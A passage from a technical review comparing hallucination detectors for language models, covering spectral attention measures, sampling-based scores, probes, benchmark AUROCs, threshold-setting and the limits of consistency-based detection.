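- Smoothness is near 1 if strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states.
- Spectral entropy is high if the variation in the hidden states is spread over many of the network's patterns.
- The high-frequency energy ratio is the share of that variation in patterns that change abruptly between linked tokens.

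Noël claims that a single measure can be a "near-perfect" detector. In a test of 1,000 tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B, 217 of which were wrong, smoothness at layer 26 caught 213 of the errors, a recall of 98.2%. But it also flagged about 690 valid calls, so its precision was only 23.6%. Flagging every call would have caught all 217 errors with nearly the same precision, 21.7%.

Smoothness is slightly informative. A reviewer flagging calls at random would have to check about 982 of every 1,000 to catch 98.2% of the errors, so smoothness saves roughly 80 checks per 1,000 calls. Its AUROC of 0.541 summarises its performance better than its recall does. This low AUROC also gives little support to Noël's interpretation that the model's attention collapses into noise when it makes a mistake, since a collapse should be easy to tell from normal behaviour.

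Combinations of measures did much better. Five measures together gave an AUROC of 0.845 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.900 for Mistral 7B, and caught 82.1% of Mistral's wrong calls with a precision of 60.5%. On financial tasks, where 61.3% of Llama's calls were wrong, a combination of three measures caught 86.1% of the errors with a precision of 81.0%. These results would be useful in practice if they held up on new calls.

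That is uncertain because a "training-free" method can still need labels. Someone has to choose the measures, the layers, the threshold and whether high or low values indicate an error. Noël recommends 50 to 100 labelled calls for setting thresholds and notes that thresholds don't transfer to other models or to substantially different tools.

Choosing the measures is also a form of fitting. Four measures in each of Llama's 32 layers make 128 candidates, and there are more than 260 million ways to pick five. The best combination on one sample will probably score better on that sample than on later calls. A developer should choose the combination on one set of labelled calls and test it on another.

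### What symmetric measures lose

Noël's method has another possible weakness: it makes attention symmetric. Dahlem and colleagues prove that measures based only on an attention map's symmetric part, or on its singular values (which are related to eigenvalues), are the same for the map and its transpose. Transposing the map reverses every link, so if token 2 drew on token 1, token 1 now draws on token 2. Such measures therefore cannot show which way information flowed.

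Their smallest example has two tokens. One matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and its transpose has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The link between the tokens runs in opposite directions in the two matrices, but averaging either one with its transpose gives the same matrix, with rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0).

The theorem matters less for models that write from left to right. Their tokens never attend to later ones, so a fully reversed attention map cannot occur. Making these models' attention maps symmetric also loses no information, because doubling the entries below the diagonal and setting those above it to 0 recovers the original.

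The loss comes when a method reduces the symmetric matrix to its eigenvalues, which do not depend on the order of the tokens. Two possible maps illustrate this:

| | Rows of the attention map | Symmetric eigenvalues | LapEigvals' eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both later tokens draw on the first | (1), (0.4, 0.6), (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 0, 0.3, 0.6 | −0.40, −0.25, 0 |
| The last token draws on both earlier ones | (1), (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0, 0.3, 0.6 | −0.50, −0.25, 0 |

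In the first map, one token supplies information to two others, while in the second, one token receives information from two others. The Fiedler value is 0.3 for both maps, so it can't distinguish them. Noël's other three measures also use hidden states, which may differ between the maps, but the network underlying these measures doesn't distinguish the maps either.

LapEigvals gives different values for the two maps, although Dahlem and colleagues list it among the methods that cannot detect direction. Their classification does not fit the formula that Binkowski and colleagues published, which averages the attention each token receives and so treats rows and columns differently. For the transpose of the earlier three-token map, the formula gives 0, 0.10 and −0.17 instead of −0.40, −0.05 and 0.

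Ignoring the direction of attention may do little harm in practice. Dahlem and colleagues used symmetric measures of how easily attention can carry information between groups of tokens, and tested them on answers of similar length. The AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, and these measures provided most of the signal in models that write from left to right.

A more serious problem for label-free detection is that the values associated with false answers changed between datasets. On HaluEval, false answers tended to have bottlenecks in their attention. On MedHallu, a set of medical questions, their attention tended to be spread too widely. A rule that works on one dataset could therefore do worse than guessing on another. Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to decide whether high or low values indicated a false answer, so their AUROCs measure how much signal exists rather than how well a finished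 detector would work.

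## Comparing detectors on the same answers and setting a threshold

The results in the original papers can't be combined into one ranking. SelfCheckGPT's 0.925 is an AUC-PR for sentences that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled. Semantic entropy's 0.790 is an AUROC for answers from six other models, with labels from GPT-4. LapEigvals' 0.889 comes from a probe trained on labelled answers to similar questions, while the other two methods used no training. A gap between these numbers could come from differences in the models, questions, labels, number of samples or training rather than from the detectors.

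### Question answering in OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues remove most of these differences by running all 16 of their detectors on the same answers. Four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) answer questions from the 17 datasets. For each question, each model writes a main answer and five samples at temperature 1.0, and every detector that needs repeated answers uses the same five. GPT-4o-mini labels the main answers. Trained detectors learn from 60% of each dataset, and AUROC is computed on a separate 20%.

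Eight of the datasets test question answering. They include trivia, multiple-choice science and questions about supplied passages. The average AUROCs for two of the models are:

| Detector | What it needs besides the main answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Five samples | 0.737 | 0.626 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | Five samples | 0.729 | 0.621 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples, usually with their probabilities | 0.625 | 0.590 |
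| EigenScore | Hidden states of five samples | 0.620 | 0.594 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Self-evaluation | One more call, in which the model grades its answer | 0.716 | 0.769 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states and labelled training answers | 0.810 | 0.809 |

Perplexity does better than SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and EigenScore on both models, even though it needs no extra answers. It does best when answers are short, because a short answer has few possible wordings and its token probabilities mostly reflect the claim. With Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC is 0.910 on TriviaQA but only 0.616 on TruthfulQA, whose questions prompt misconceptions that a model may state confidently.

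SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes the model's hidden states as input. Its lead depends on training with labelled answers to the same kinds of questions as those in the test. Without them, its score may fall well short of 0.81, since probes can lose much of their accuracy on new datasets. OpenHalDet also includes a "semantic entropy probe", but Li and colleagues trained it on the hallucination labels instead of on entropy. Its scores (0.810 and 0.648) are therefore results for another supervised probe, not for the method Kossen and colleagues proposed.

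Self-evaluation is the best untrained detector for Qwen3-8B, but it did much worse with older models. Bouchard and Chauhan found that it had an AUROC of only 0.51 with Gemini 1.0 Pro on SVAMP's maths problems. Newer models may be better at grading themselves, but the two tests also scored the verdicts differently. Bouchard and Chauhan used three levels (correct, uncertain and incorrect), while Li and colleagues used the probability of the verdict where it was available.

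### Mathematics, code and summaries

The order changes with the task. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | Mathematics | Code | Summaries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.810 | 0.554 | 0.644 | 0.665 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.666 | 0.521 | 0.602 |
| EigenScore | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| Perplexity | 0.783 | 0.638 | 0.644 | 0.832 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.798 | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.629 |
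| SAPLMA | 0.833 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.932 |

SelfCheckGPT with NLI ranks near the top for mathematics and last for code, which is very different from the ordinary sentences that NLI models learn from. The mathematics figure covers only school problems, from GSM8K and SVAMP. On TheoremQA, which requires university-level theorems, the detector scores 0.526, consistent with its poor results on AIME.

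No detector does well on summaries. The highest AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.677, even counting the detectors left out of the table. Two faithful summaries can mention different parts of a document, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of an error.

Some of these differences are too small to trust. HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, has only 33 test answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, SelfCheckGPT with NLI has an AUROC of 0.526 there, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.309 to 0.761. On TriviaQA, which has 1,964 answers, the interval is narrower, from 0.829 to 0.863.

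Some test sets also contain very few errors. AUROC is calculated from pairs of one false and one correct answer, so we can estimate the number of pairs from the published scores. Qwen3-8B's scores on SVAMP fit 402 pairs, which probably means 3 false answers and 134 correct ones. Its scores on HotpotQA, one of the eight question-answering datasets, fit at most 128 pairs. Leaving out HotpotQA lowers SAPLMA's average for Qwen3-8B from 0.809 to 0.788 and self-evaluation's from 0.769 to 0.740, but the order in the first table stays the same.

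AUROCs near 0.5 are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues use the test answers to choose the direction of each score. If high scores go with correct answers and the AUROC is 0.42, they reverse the scores and report 0.58. With a test set as small as HumanEval's, random scores would get an average AUROC of nearly 0.6 this way. A user without labels can't tell whether to reverse a score.

The ranking may also change with larger models. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT with NLI falls from 0.920 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.720 with Llama-3.3-70B, while self-evaluation only falls from 0.878 to 0.858. This may be because the larger model's remaining errors are less arbitrary, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also tested no closed models, so their results are only a rough guide to detecting errors in leading commercial models.

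### Why semantic entropy does worse than in its own paper

Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 in the *Nature* study, compared with 0.625 and 0.590 for question answering in OpenHalDet. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since OpenHalDet includes supplied passages and multiple-choice questions and the *Nature* study used neither. The method also differs in several ways.

Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, which probably explains only a little of the gap. Five equally weighted answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so many questions get the same entropy. But SelfCheckGPT with NLI gets 0.737 from the same five samples, so they contain enough disagreement to find many of the errors.

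**Grouping the answers** may explain more. Li and colleagues tested for entailment with a RoBERTa model because the usual DeBERTa model would not run in their software. The same RoBERTa model worked in SelfCheckGPT. But semantic entropy groups answers only when they fully entail each other, and two step-by-step solutions to a maths problem seldom do, even when they reach the same result.

**Weighting the answers** is the explanation with the most evidence. The *Nature* study normalised each answer's probability for length. Li and colleagues describe weights based on the log-likelihood of the whole sequence, without normalising for length. Suppose five answers of 40 tokens have five different meanings and log-likelihoods of −20, −24, −25, −27 and −30. Without length normalisation, the first answer gets 97% of the weight and the entropy is 0.14, as if the model were nearly certain. With length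 normalisation, the entropy is 1.61, the same as if each answer were counted equally.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, compared probability-weighted and counted semantic entropy on the same 20 samples. They also tested the soft count of meanings from the answer-similarity Laplacian. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROCs were:

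| Score | HaluEval | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, weighted by probability | 0.622 | 0.653 | 0.847 |
| Semantic entropy, counted | 0.788 | 0.852 | 0.920 |
| Soft count of meanings | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.943 |

Counting did better than weighting in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.07 to 0.20. The gap was smallest on TriviaQA, where answers are short, as one would expect if length distorts the weights. The weighted version did worse even with 20 samples, so drawing more samples does not fix it.

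The AUROCs are not comparable with OpenHalDet's because Li, Magesh and Veeravalli label questions rather than single answers. On CoQA and TriviaQA, a question counts as "non-hallucinated" only if at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers resemble the reference answer. A question with 12 correct answers and 8 false ones counts as hallucinated, so the label partly measures the same disagreement as the detectors.

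A result from Bouchard and Chauhan supports the same conclusion. On SVAMP, counted semantic entropy over 16 answers had an AUROC of 0.88 with Gemini 1.0 Pro, while OpenHalDet's version had 0.503 with Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison is weaker evidence because the models and prompts also differ.

The weighting may explain less of the low score for Qwen3-8B, because some of that model's results may already use the counted version of semantic entropy. OpenHalDet's code gives every sample equal weight when the samples' probabilities are missing. In the same situation, it computes length-normalised entropy from the main answer's token probabilities, which would give it the same AUROC as perplexity. The two AUROCs are identical for Qwen3-8B on 13 of the 17 datasets.

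**Label noise** can't explain most of the gap. If a share a of the answers labelled false are really correct, a share b of those labelled correct are really false, and the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, then:

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels in each group were wrong, a true AUROC of 0.790 would appear as 0.732. For it to appear as 0.625, the error rates in the two groups would have to add up to 0.57, which is implausibly high. Label noise also affects every detector in the benchmark, so it can't easily explain why semantic entropy scores lower than SelfCheckGPT on the same answers.

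Labelling mistakes are sometimes related to the scores, though. Labels based on word overlap favour detectors that also measure word overlap, such as lexical similarity. When Li, Magesh and Veeravalli replaced these labels with labels from a language model, lexical similarity did much worse on HaluEval, while semantic entropy improved slightly.

OpenHalDet may also understate EigenScore's performance, because it averages the hidden states over all tokens in the last layer and samples at temperature 1.0. Chen and colleagues used the last token in a middle layer, which worked better in their tests, and a temperature of 0.5. Mi and colleagues kept the original layer and token when they used EigenScore as a baseline.

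### Other comparisons on shared answers

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, tested several of the same detectors on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, using the settings from each original paper. Semantic entropy beat perplexity in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the opposite of OpenHalDet's result for question answering. It beat SelfCheckGPT in eight of the 12. SAPLMA did better than all the untrained detectors every time. (Some individual figures look doubtful. For Llama-2-7B, three detectors have identical AUROCs on two different datasets.)

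The advantage of trained probes on familiar questions is therefore better established than any order among the untrained detectors.

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for combining signals. Its detector makes about 30 model calls per question and computes 31 measurements, such as the semantic entropy of the samples and whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. A trained classifier combines these into one score. On Mistral-7B's answers to seven datasets, the detector had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy and about 0.58 for simplified versions of SelfCheckGPT.

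Most of that advantage may come from mixing datasets with very different error rates. Mistral-7B hallucinated on 27% of the questions in BoolQ and 85% of those in MuSiQue. A detector that scored every answer by its dataset's hallucination rate would have an AUROC of about 0.78, even though it could not distinguish true from false answers within a dataset. This calculation uses the paper's dataset sizes, which add up to 6,017 rather than the stated total of 7,617.

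Bera and colleagues standardise each measurement separately for each dataset, which removes differences in the averages. But the entropy of five answers can take only a few values, and standardising turns those values into different numbers for each dataset. A classifier could still use these numbers to recognise which dataset a question came from.

BEACON's AUROC ranged from 0.541 on BoolQ to 0.751 on TruthfulQA when it was trained and tested within single datasets. Having fewer training examples may explain part of the drop. The baselines are also weaker than they could be. A score called cluster entropy has an AUROC of 0.281, so reversing it would give 0.719, well above the 0.595 for semantic entropy. Some labels may also be wrong, because an answer counts as correct if its embedding is close enough to the reference answer's, and two sentences that differ only in a date can easily meet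 that threshold.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, compared six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, 0.688, followed by self-consistency, a relative of SelfCheckGPT, with 0.638. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for false ones. Cherif suggests that these small models repeat common misconceptions consistently but phrase correct answers in more varied ways. Cherif reversed the score after seeing this pattern, so the reported results for semantic entropy are better than a user would have got.

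The rankings in HalluScan depend on very few answers. In 18 of its 72 settings, all the answers had the same label, which leaves the AUROC undefined. Self-consistency's AUROC of 0.932 on commonsense questions comes from a set of answers with only five hallucinations. Giving each setting equal weight, instead of pooling the answers, ranks self-consistency above self-evaluation.

### Where LapEigvals fits

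LapEigvals is not among OpenHalDet's 16 detectors. No published test appears to compare its original version with SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and EigenScore on the same answers.

*CHORD* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It runs a version of LapEigvals alongside perplexity, semantic entropy and EigenScore, but trains that version on one model's answers and tests it on other models' answers. To allow this transfer, it makes the attention maps symmetric and keeps the smallest non-trivial eigenvalues, whereas the original LapEigvals uses directed maps and keeps the largest. The results therefore don't show how the original would rank if it were trained and tested on the same model's answers.

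Other recent studies compare LapEigvals mainly with related methods. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests it against other attention-based detectors. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) uses it as the main baseline and reports an average AUROC improvement of about 0.034 over its baselines. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) includes EigenScore and LapEigvals in separate comparisons.

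Results from different papers can't reliably fill the gap. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHalDet reports 0.917 for SAPLMA and 0.910 for perplexity, while Binkowski and colleagues report 0.889 for LapEigvals. Both papers use labels from GPT-4o-mini, but each generated its own answers, and Binkowski and colleagues reported the best result from five choices of how many eigenvalues to keep. Perplexity is still the obvious detector to try first because it is much simpler than the other two.

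### Computation and labelling costs

Li and colleagues timed the detectors with Llama-3.2-3B on a single GPU, averaging over four datasets. The times include gathering the evidence that each detector needs:

| Detector | Extra generations per question | Seconds for 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 173.9 |
| EigenScore | 5 | 433.7 |
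| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 5 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 443.8 |

The detectors that use samples take nearly 100 times as long as perplexity, and almost all of that time is spent generating the samples. After that, computing semantic entropy takes 0.07 seconds per question and EigenScore less than 0.01. A developer who has already generated five samples can therefore compute several scores from them in little extra time. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

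Self-evaluation takes extra time because the model writes an average of 68 tokens before giving its verdict. Asking the model for only a confidence number took 10.9 seconds for 100 questions, but this method's AUROC in this test was 0.577, compared with 0.748 for self-evaluation.

SAPLMA's 4.6 seconds don't include the time needed to label answers. The timing test used at most 100 answers per dataset, so SAPLMA had about 60 for training. Its average AUROC was 0.583, compared with 0.725 on the same four datasets in the full benchmark. The test sets were tiny, so the drop and the other AUROCs from the timing test are imprecise, but 60 labelled answers are too few to train a probe well when it takes thousands of numbers as input.

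Using different detectors for different questions can also save computation. Cherif sent 40% of questions to an NLI check, which needed no extra generations, and the rest to detectors that required more computation. This cut the average computation by a factor of about 1.7, but the AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634.

### From a score to a decision

AUROC doesn't measure the share of a detector's flags that are right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them hallucinated, and a detector flags 70% of the hallucinations and 30% of the correct answers. It then flags 140 hallucinations and 240 correct answers, so only 140 of its 380 flags, or 37%, are right.

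In general, if h is the share of answers that are hallucinated, r the share of hallucinations that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are right = rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

A detector with an AUROC of about 0.77 could have the rates in this example, if its scores for false and correct answers formed two bell curves of equal width. This is close to perplexity's 0.760 for Llama-3.1-8B. With a stricter threshold, the same detector would catch about 40% of the hallucinations at a false alarm rate of 10%. The effect depends heavily on how common hallucinations are:

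| Hallucinated | Threshold | False answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | Looser | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 200 of 1,000 | Stricter | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 50 of 1,000 | Looser | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| 50 of 1,000 | Stricter | 20 | 95 | 17% |

A flag is therefore less likely to be correct when the model hallucinates less often, even if the detector works as well as before. At a 5% hallucination rate, reviewers using the looser threshold would check about nine flagged answers for each error they found, compared with 20 if they checked answers at random.

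Real detectors can have similar rates. With a Qwen model, Noël's smoothness measure caught 156 of 200 wrong tool calls at a precision of 40%. This works out to 390 flagged calls, 234 of them valid.

A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the false alarm rates that matter in practice. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli found that lexical similarity had an AUROC of 0.856 on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B but caught none of the hallucinations at a false alarm rate of 10%. Counted semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.909, caught 78% at the same rate. For applications that can tolerate only a few false alarms, it is better to compare detectors at the highest acceptable false alarm rate.

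### Choosing a threshold on held-out answers

A threshold from a paper is of little use, because scores shift with the model, the temperature and the number of samples. To set one, the developer needs labelled answers from the system in question. These should be separate from any used to train a probe or pick a detector.

To keep false alarms at around 10%, a developer can take 200 held-out answers known to be correct, sort them by score and set the threshold so that 20 lie above it. With only 200 answers, the true false alarm rate could easily be between 6% and 14%. The developer should then check how many held-out hallucinations score above the threshold.

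A developer can also use costs to set the threshold. If missing an error costs 20 times as much as reviewing an answer, then reviewing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. Raw scores aren't probabilities, so the developer has to estimate that chance from the held-out data. If 12 of the 100 held-out answers with scores between 0.3 and 0.4 are false, the estimate for that range is 12%.

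Bouchard and Chauhan use part of the data to choose the threshold that maximises F1, which combines precision and recall, and then measure F1 on the rest. They repeat this for five different splits. Their best F1 on SVAMP was 0.89, but they treat correct answers, rather than wrong ones, as the positive class. The model was right 70% of the time, so accepting every answer would already give an F1 of 0.82.

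A system can withhold flagged answers instead of sending them to a reviewer. In the example with 200 hallucinations, withholding the 380 answers above the looser threshold leaves 620, of which 60 are false. The error rate falls from 20% to about 10%, but users lose 240 correct answers. On Natural Questions, Bouchard and Chauhan raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy from 28% to 63% by keeping only answers with a confidence of at least 0.6. A figure like this should always come with the share of questions that the system still answers.

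### Combining detectors with a limit on false alarms

A developer who does not know in advance which detector will work best can average several scores, with weights chosen on labelled answers. Bouchard and Chauhan's weighted average ranked in the top two by F1 on all six of their datasets, but its improvement over the best single detector was small or absent. The clearest gain was on GSM8K, where F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.62. On PopQA, F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.49.

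Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combine scores in a way that also limits false alarms. The method needs a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly:

1. Compute every detector's score for each calibration question and for the new question.
2. Turn each new score into a p-value: (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + the number of calibration questions). If 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02.
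3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Compare the j-th smallest with αj / (K(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)), where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, K is the number of detectors and ε is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set.
5. Flag the question if any p-value is at or below its limit.

With three detectors, α = 0.1 and the safety margin left out, the limits are 0.018, 0.036 and 0.055. If the p-values are 0.030, 0.035 and 0.20, the smallest is above its limit of 0.018, but the second is below its limit of 0.036, so the method flags the question. Two moderately suspicious scores can therefore trigger a flag when neither would on its own.

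If the calibration set is large enough, the false alarm rate stays below α with a high probability that the developer chooses in advance. This guarantee holds even if the detectors are not independent, but new questions must resemble the calibration questions. It does not cover how many hallucinations the method catches. If all the detectors miss an error that the model repeats in every sample, the combination will miss it too.

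Across all the tests, the combined method had an average AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single score, the soft count of meanings. Simple averaging and majority voting both scored 0.872. On CoQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the combined method caught 74% of hallucinations at a false alarm rate of 10%, compared with 72% for the soft count and 58% for counted semantic entropy. Combining scores therefore mainly protects developers from choosing a bad detector, and it adds little for those who already know that the soft count works well.

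Adding weak detectors can also make a combination worse. On CoQA with Qwen3-4B, which tends to give longer answers, the counted versions of semantic entropy did badly, and the combination did worse than both the soft count and lexical similarity.

### A procedure for choosing a detector

1. **Label some real answers.** A few hundred from the system's own users are more informative than a public benchmark. With 40 hallucinations and 160 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so small differences between detectors mean little.

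2. **Start with the cheapest scores.** Test answer length first, then perplexity if the provider supplies token probabilities. With text only, test self-evaluation. If the answers are based on a document, compare them with the document as well.

3. **Try sampling if the budget allows.** Draw five samples for each labelled question and compute SelfCheckGPT, counted semantic entropy and the soft count of meanings from the same set. For answers that are a single number or name, compare only that part. Add EigenScore if hidden states are available, since it needs few further calculations. Keep the samples only if they catch clearly more errors than the cheaper scores at an acceptable false alarm rate.

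4. **Train a probe if there are enough labels.** This requires access to the model's internals and preferably at least several hundred labelled answers. Test a probe on hidden states alongside LapEigvals, and include some questions on topics that were not in the training set.

5. **Combine scores if no single one is reliable.** Use the p-value method if a limit on false alarms matters and there are enough correctly answered questions for calibration. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli used 1,000.

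6. **Set the threshold on fresh labelled answers.** Estimate how many flags will be right at the hallucination rate seen in real use, and check that reviewers can handle that number.

7. **Repeat the check after any change** to the model, the prompt or the kinds of questions users ask. Label some unflagged answers too, because the flagged ones alone can't reveal how many errors the detector misses.

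## False answers that stay consistent, from training or from another agent

SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and EigenScore all measure disagreement among a model's sampled answers. If the model gives the same false answer every time, that answer gets the same score as a true one given every time, so no threshold can separate them. The model may have learned the false answer in training or taken it from a message that another AI system put in its prompt.

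### Why agreement can't separate true from false

The problem also arises when the answers vary. If ten sampled answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning, the semantic entropy is 0.90 whether the six answers are right or wrong.

If new measurements showed that the heating value of coke was 28.0 after all, the model's answer would change from false to true. The probabilities the model gives to its possible answers would stay the same, and so would any score computed from them. As *Semantic Energy* explains, entropy reflects how likely an answer is relative to the model's other answers, not how likely it is to be right.

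The argument applies to SelfCheckGPT, every version of semantic entropy, and the soft count of meanings. EigenScore and semantic entropy probes have the same weakness, even though they use hidden states.

Consistent false answers are less of a problem for a probe trained on truth labels, such as LapEigvals. The labels provide information from outside the model, and the probe uses the model's internal signals from a single answer. Those signals may differ between a true answer and a false one even if the model repeats both every time, but the difference may be small or vary by topic.

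### Tests on consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors separate two kinds of error, consistent and inconsistent, from correct answers. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a false answer as a consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

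These are the average AUROCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ (a set of science questions):

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors | Range for consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True), the model's verdict on its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.53–0.75 |
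| Hidden-state probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy is the best untrained detector for inconsistent errors and the worst for consistent ones, where its AUROC is 0.46. That is about what we would expect if every consistent error has an entropy of 0. A correct answer can then tie with an error but can't score lower, so if 92% of correct answers tie, the AUROC is half of 0.92, or 0.46.

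The probes do much better, although they too lose accuracy on consistent errors. They use hidden states rather than attention, so the results are only indirect evidence about LapEigvals.

A good overall AUROC can hide this weakness because it averages over both kinds of error. With the figures in the table, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of about 0.80 if 20% of the errors were consistent, and 0.67 if half were.

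The share of consistent errors may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. This could help explain why SelfCheckGPT did worse with a larger Llama model in OpenHalDet. The models date from 2024, so the share may differ in current ones.

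Misconceptions are a particularly hard case. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models multiple-choice questions and varied the prompt, for example by shuffling the worked examples or the answer options. On TruthfulQA, most errors stayed the same across prompts. Many more answers changed on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy on Med-HALT was about 35% with every prompt, but its choice changed on about 60% of the questions.

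Ganesh and colleagues also compared average detector scores across the 16 models. On TruthfulQA, none of the four detectors they tried, including perplexity and an adaptation of SelfCheckGPT, gave significantly different scores to correct and incorrect answers, but all four did so for consistent and inconsistent answers. They conclude that detectors measure consistency, not correctness. That is too sweeping, because the SelfCheckGPT adaptation did separate correct from incorrect answers on the other two datasets in the main comparison.

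*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The average entropy was 0.115 for false answers and 0.060 for correct ones, so the model rarely varied its answer, whether it was right or wrong. But a probe's advantage depends on its training examples, as LapEigvals' poor transfer from TriviaQA to TruthfulQA showed.

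### When one false claim leads to another

A model can also build on an error within a single answer, because each token it writes depends on the earlier ones. If it gives someone the wrong profession in a biography, it may invent a matching employer in the next sentence.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that detectors are blind to much of this process. The argument compares a model with a stronger model, which serves as a stand-in for the truth. For each possible next token, the disagreement δ is the natural logarithm of the model's probability minus that of the stronger model's probability. Its average square has two parts:

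average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the stronger model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The values of δ are 1.10 and −1.95. Weighted by the first model's probabilities, they have an average of 0.79 and a variance of 0.83. If the stronger model also gave 0.9 and 0.1, the average and variance would both be 0. The first model's entropy is 0.33 nats in either case, so it can't reveal the disagreement.

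Chakrabarti measured token entropy and the disagreement around the first false claim in long answers. The model's token entropy jumped, but half of the jump disappeared in less than one token, so a token-level detector gets only a brief signal. The spread of the disagreement (the square root of its variance) took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall by half.

Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy on long answers that four Qwen3 models wrote to prompts on 401 topics. Claude split the answers into claims and searched the web for support. An NLI model then compared each unsupported claim with 25 sampled answers to the same prompt and labelled each sample as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neutral. The score was the entropy of these three labels, which can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10.

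The test compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims that followed it directly:

| Model | First unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that follow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

The differences are statistically clear, and they matter because follow-on claims outnumbered first claims by 10,900 to 2,858. Chakrabarti also implemented the prompting version of SelfCheckGPT but reports no scores for it.

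"Blind" is too strong a word for these results. The table has no scores for true claims, so we can't use it to judge how well semantic entropy separates them from false ones. The 25 samples also started from the original prompt and did not have to continue from the first false claim, so the lower entropy is not direct evidence that this claim made the model more certain.

Another possible explanation is that the other samples seldom mention a follow-on detail. If 24 samples are neutral towards a claim and one entails it, the entropy is 0.17, the same as the average for Qwen3-8B. SelfCheckGPT with prompting would give that claim a score of 0.96, because 24 of the 25 samples don't support it. Follow-on claims could therefore have low entropy but high SelfCheckGPT scores.

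### Reasoning that reinforces an early error

Reasoning models write a long series of steps before they answer, so they can correct an early error or build on it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, using questions about the technical documents that define internet protocols, where they could check each claim.

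In one test, each question contained about three false statements, and only cases in which repeated answers largely agreed were kept. Of 863 questions, 484 met this standard with a hallucinated answer and only 92 with an answer that rejected the false statements.

In the hallucinated cases, the model adopted 26% of the false statements, corrected 29% and rejected 45%. Its reasoning also contained about five false statements of its own per question. Lu and colleagues found that the model sometimes recognised an error in the question and then invented facts that supported the error anyway.

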